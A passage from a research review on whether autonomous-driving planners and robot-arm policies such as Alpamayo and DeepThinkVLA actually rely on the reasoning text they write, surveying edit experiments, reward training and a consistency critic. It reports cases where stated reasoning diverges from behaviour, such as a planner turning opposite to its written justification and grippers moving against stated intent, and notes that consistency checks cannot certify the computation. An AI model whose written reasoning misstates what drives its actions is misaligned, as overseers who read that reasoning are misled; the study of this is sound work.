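Neither training the agent to write reasons nor removing its cameras changed the scores. An agent that couldn't see red lights or pedestrians did as well as one that could see them and write about them, because a car's speed and recent path are usually enough to predict where it will go in the next three seconds. The result is partly due to the test. If an agent can score 92 without cameras, the score is unlikely to show whether reasoning helps in the rare situations that call for it.

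These comparisons are also between separately trained agents, so they show that an agent can do without reasoning, but not whether an agent that writes reasons relies on them. To test this, Song and colleagues took a trained agent and replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another situation. They left the images unchanged and let the agent plan its path. The scores were 92.39 and 92.17, almost the same as before. If the agent had followed the new decisions, it would have turned or stopped in the wrong places and scored much worse. The edit changed only the decision, so the agent could still have been using the scene description that came before it.

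Attention figures alone could have misled an engineer into concluding that the written reasoning mattered most. In a version of this agent with further reinforcement learning, 21 per cent of the planned path's attention in the middle layers went to the written reasoning, compared with 18 per cent to the text inputs.

Song and colleagues also altered the text inputs, which requires no retraining. They added a small sideways component to the car's stated velocity, equal to a fraction δ of its speed v, and measured how far the end of the planned path moved. They divided that distance by δ·v·T, which is how far the car would drift sideways over the planning period T if it continued at the altered velocity. At 10 metres per second, with δ = 0.1 and T = 3 seconds, the drift would be 3 metres. A planner should respond to its own velocity, so a ratio near 1 needn't be a fault. But at δ = 0.1 the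 ratio averaged 2.17, meaning the end of the path moved about twice as far as the car would have drifted.

In their most telling edit, the researchers mirrored the car's recent path from left to right. The agent then planned its manoeuvre in the opposite direction, but its stated reasoning, based on the unchanged images, still supported the original direction. This happened in every sample they inspected. The planned path therefore depended on something the stated reasons left out.

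### Does reinforcement learning help?

Song and colleagues tried to use reward to teach agents to use their reasoning. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. On 1,000 new situations, they rewarded agents for accurate positions, accurate speeds and a correctly formatted answer.

The agent that had already learned to reason by imitation got slightly worse, with scores of 92.25 and 91.74. A model that skipped imitation and learned only from reward improved from 31.50 to 77.84 in the open-loop test, but when the researchers trained it without the text inputs, it reached only 27.84. They conclude that reward had strengthened the reliance on speed and recent path, and they describe the agent trained without text inputs as falling well below the untrained model. That is true of its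 open-loop scores at two and three seconds, but its closed-loop score at three seconds was higher than the untrained model's (55.44 against 36.99), although it collided about twice as often.

The failure makes sense because the reward did not compare the reasoning with the path, and the agents could already predict the path from the text inputs.

Alpamayo is a driving model trained by imitation and then by reinforcement. Foutter and colleagues compared the model before and after the reinforcement stage in 200 driving situations. For each situation, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned the more accurate path.

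If better reasoning caused the better driving, the gains should have appeared mainly where the reasoning improved. Gains in sideways position were most reliable in those cases. But the later version also tended to do better when neither version's reasoning fitted the scene and the two were of similar quality, and even when the earlier version's reasoning was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving "inconclusive", which seems right for 200 samples split into several groups. The comparison also involves no change to the reasoning text, so it can't show whether either version used its reasoning.

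### A condition for faithfulness, and a weaker substitute

Foutter and colleagues do write down what such a test would have to show. In their planner, the reasoning has three stages: a description of the scene, z_1, a justification, z_2, and a decision from a fixed list, z_3, such as "turn right". They call a policy mechanistically faithful if, for any stage k and any replacement text z'_k,

p(a | do(z_k = z'_k), o, z_{<k}) = E[p(a | z_3)],

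where the average runs over the later stages that the policy writes after the replacement. The observation o appears on the left and not on the right. Once someone has changed the text, what the camera shows can no longer affect the action. If the decision changes from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, however clear the road ahead.

This condition is stricter than Roy and colleagues' definition of causal faithfulness, and probably too strict for a real car. Read literally, it requires the same distribution of paths for every "turn right", whatever the shape of the junction. A longer text could describe the junction, but it would also leave more room for the leakage that affects concept bottlenecks.

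The researchers consider it impractical to train directly for mechanistic faithfulness, so they train for consistency instead. The reasoning counts as consistent only if five pairs agree: scene and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. Given a perfect judge of agreement, a mechanistically faithful policy would always pass this test, but an unfaithful policy could pass too.

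For example, suppose a planner's camera shows a cyclist. Its text output states that there is a cyclist ahead, that it should therefore slow down, and that its decision is to yield. It then plans a path that slows down. All five pairs agree, but the planner may have computed the path from the image alone. In that case, the cyclist is a common cause of the text and the braking, as in an agent with an explanation head. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that checking consistency can filter out unfaithful reasoning but does not certify the computation behind it.

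Their critic, Pinocchio, is a 4-billion-parameter model that judges whether a pair agrees. They trained it on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's own balanced accuracy on new examples was 87 per cent. They then used its judgments as an extra reward when training planners with GRPO on about 100,000 driving situations. The table gives results for about 20,000 situations recorded in Germany, whereas the training data came from the United States.

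| Training | All five pairs consistent | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Then reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Then reward for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Then reward for an accurate path and for Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio improved consistency by 18 percentage points over rewarding the path alone and by 4 points over the method that compared reasoning with an expert's. Path error rose by about 4 per cent. Most of the advantage was in the agreement between the reasoning and the path, which matters most here. Gemini both supplied the critic's labels and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini judges consistency.

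The researchers also edited hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes. Their planner mentioned the hazard and changed its path accordingly in 7.6 per cent of them, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of that model. They report a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three.

Unlike these scores, *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) involves changing the text in a finished planner, Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers trained a separate model to predict, from the camera images and a half-written piece of reasoning, whether the complete reasoning would be correct. When a mistake looked likely, this model steered the choice of the next words, without changing the driving model. According to an AI judge, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent.

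The driving also improved on the 300 simulated drives that were hardest for the unsteered model, where the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent, a statistically significant change. Over all 888 drives, the fall was small and not significant. Since the researchers had changed only the text, the improvement on the hard drives is good evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 uses its reasoning at least some of the time. Training may explain the difference from the DriveMind agents, because Foutter and colleagues cite Alpamayo as an example of work that encourages agreement between reasoning and action. The choice of drives may also explain it, because a car's speed and recent path are a poorer guide on a difficult drive.

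### DeepThinkVLA and reward for success

DeepThinkVLA is the best test of whether reward can make a policy use the text it writes, because three groups have studied it and reached different conclusions. The 2.9-billion-parameter policy runs mostly in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. At each step it writes a few sentences about where things are and what to do next, then produces ten movements at once. Those movements can depend on the sentences, the camera images and the instruction.

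Yin and colleagues first trained the model on demonstrations with added reasoning, 273,465 frames in all. Then they let it attempt the tasks and gave it a reward of 1 for success, plus a small reward for correct formatting. For attempt i at a task, the training signal is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where R_i is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are over a group of attempts. Every word and every movement in the attempt receives the same A_i. If one attempt in four succeeds, its value is about 1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6.

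When an attempt succeeds, training makes the sentences the policy produced during it more likely, even if the movements didn't depend on them. Training can favour useful sentences only to the extent that the movements already depend on what the sentences say, and it doesn't directly reward that dependence.

Yin and colleagues argue that reward nevertheless made the policy use its reasoning, which had not affected its actions before. Their main evidence comes from tests in which they restricted the robot's joints, so that it had to reach the same goals by different movements. The table shows how many percentage points each model's success rate fell compared with normal conditions.

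| Model | Loss with its reasoning | Loss with the reasoning masked |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable model that writes no reasoning | 31.6 | – |
| DeepThinkVLA before reward training | 32.0 | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA after reward training | 24.4 | 27.7 |

Before reward training, DeepThinkVLA lost as much as a model without reasoning. Masking its text made the loss worse by 3.9 points before reward training and by 3.3 points afterwards. Reward training clearly made the policy more robust, but these figures don't show that it made the policy depend more on its text.

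Another comparison suggests that much of the benefit of reasoning arises during training. A version that went through the same reward training but never learned to write reasoning succeeded in 93.8 per cent of ordinary LIBERO tasks. The full model succeeded in 97.0 per cent, and in 96.5 per cent when the researchers masked its text, so it kept 2.7 points of its 3.2-point advantage without the text. Learning to write the reasoning seems to have improved the policy much as an explanation head improved the odd-one-out agents.

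The text does affect the policy's actions, though. On LIBERO-Goal, one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, masking the reasoning lowered success only from 96.8 to 96.0 per cent, but replacing it with random content lowered success to 60.2 per cent. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy follows its text if there is any and otherwise relies on the images. Random content could also disrupt the policy, as an edit that is too large can disrupt a network's memory.

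### Correct reasoning against a wrong instruction

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, designed a cleaner test of whether DeepThinkVLA's movements depend on the content of its text. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which all take place in the same scene. The camera shows objects such as a stove, a bowl and a bottle of wine, but nothing in the image indicates whether the robot should turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate, so the goal can come only from language.

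The researchers replaced every object name in a text with another, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied this edit to the instruction, to the reasoning or to neither, and ran 600 episodes under each condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
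| Objects renamed | The policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

For the last row, the researchers had the policy write its reasoning from the correct instruction and the current image. They then gave that text to a separate run of the same policy, which had only the wrong instruction. Success rose by 47.8 percentage points over the row above, with gains on all ten tasks ranging from 10 to 87 points. The inserted text was the only input that named the right goal, so the movements must have depended on its content.

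Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would recover to 5 to 15 points below normal, but it remained 38.0 points below. The wrong instruction presumably still influenced the policy, though the conflict between the two texts may itself have been harmful. They also list reasons to be careful about the size of the recovery. Inserting the correct text also removes wrong text, and they could not separate the two effects because they had no condition with a wrong instruction and no reasoning. The inserted text also had a slightly different format from text the policy normally writes.

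### Edits that change the movement but not as described

Karnik and colleagues kept the instruction correct and edited the reasoning in 100 episodes. They inverted one type of claim at a time, for example changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding", or "grasp" to "release". They also tried correct reasoning, gibberish and no text.

The policy succeeded 86 per cent of the time with its own reasoning, 89 per cent with correct reasoning, 91 per cent with the chosen action inverted, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no reasoning. None of these differences was statistically significant, though with 100 episodes the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

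The edits changed the robot's movements, and the gripper command differed from the original run in 19 to 27 per cent of the edited steps, depending on the edit. But inverting the chosen action changed the gripper command less often than gibberish did, and no edit detectably changed how closely the robot approached its target. In the terms used for replaced texts, the text drove the action here but was not causally faithful.

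They found a similarly loose link between text and action when they left the text unaltered. Most of the policy's reasoning stated an intention to grasp or release something. In the ten movements that followed, the gripper's fingers moved as stated in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and hardly moved in the rest. In many of the cases with little movement, the text probably just came early, since a robot may write about grasping a bowl while its arm is still on the way. Timing is a less plausible explanation for the opposite movements. After the text stated an intention to release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

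Finally, they steered DeepThinkVLA's reasoning as they had steered Alpamayo's. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but the success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

### What could reconcile the results

The three groups tested the same family of models, but they changed different things and measured different outcomes.

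| | Yin and colleagues | Trinh and colleagues | Karnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All of LIBERO, some with restricted joints | LIBERO-Goal | Steering on LIBERO-Plus, which changes textures, lighting and distracting objects |
| Instruction | Correct | Wrong in the main test | Correct |
| Change to the reasoning | Masked or random | Objects renamed, or correct text inserted | One type of claim inverted, correct text, gibberish or none |
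| Outcome | Success | Success on the original task | Success, gripper movement and approach to the target |

Whether the instruction is correct probably explains most of the disagreement. A correct instruction already gives the policy its goal, so the policy's own text adds little, but if the instruction is wrong, the policy can get the right goal only from correct reasoning. A policy that takes its goal from any available language, and uses the images to time the closing of the gripper, would produce most of these results.

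The type of claim matters for a similar reason. The camera usually shows whether the gripper is holding something, so the policy has good evidence against a false sentence about it. In LIBERO-Goal, no image can contradict a false sentence about the goal. According to Karnik and colleagues, an earlier version of Trinh and colleagues' work found that the policy responds to object names but not to spatial terms, the order of steps or whether the words make sense, which fits this account.

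When Trinh and colleagues gave a robot a correct instruction but renamed the objects in its reasoning, its success rate fell by 20.8 points. Karnik and colleagues found no detectable effect from changing object names, with an interval from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain. The mix of tasks could account for the difference. In earlier runs across all of LIBERO, Trinh and colleagues measured losses of 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal and 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points on the other three task groups. The average loss across all four groups is 8.4 points, which is outside Karnik and colleagues' interval, but without LIBERO-Goal it is 4.7 points, which is just inside. The two results are compatible if few of Karnik and colleagues' 100 episodes came from LIBERO-Goal.

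Meaningless text lowered the performance of Yin and colleagues' policy by an average of 11.7 points but did not detectably harm Karnik and colleagues' policy. The reason for the difference is unclear. The random text in Yin and colleagues' test may have included the names of other objects, or the two groups may have used different versions of the model.

A further experiment on LIBERO-Goal could test the main explanation by keeping the instruction correct, renaming the target in the reasoning to another object on the table, and recording which object the robot handles. Trinh and colleagues looked at five similar episodes, all with the instruction to turn on the stove. When the reasoning named something that wasn't in the scene, such as milk, the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the two episodes where the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table, the robot went for the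 cream cheese.
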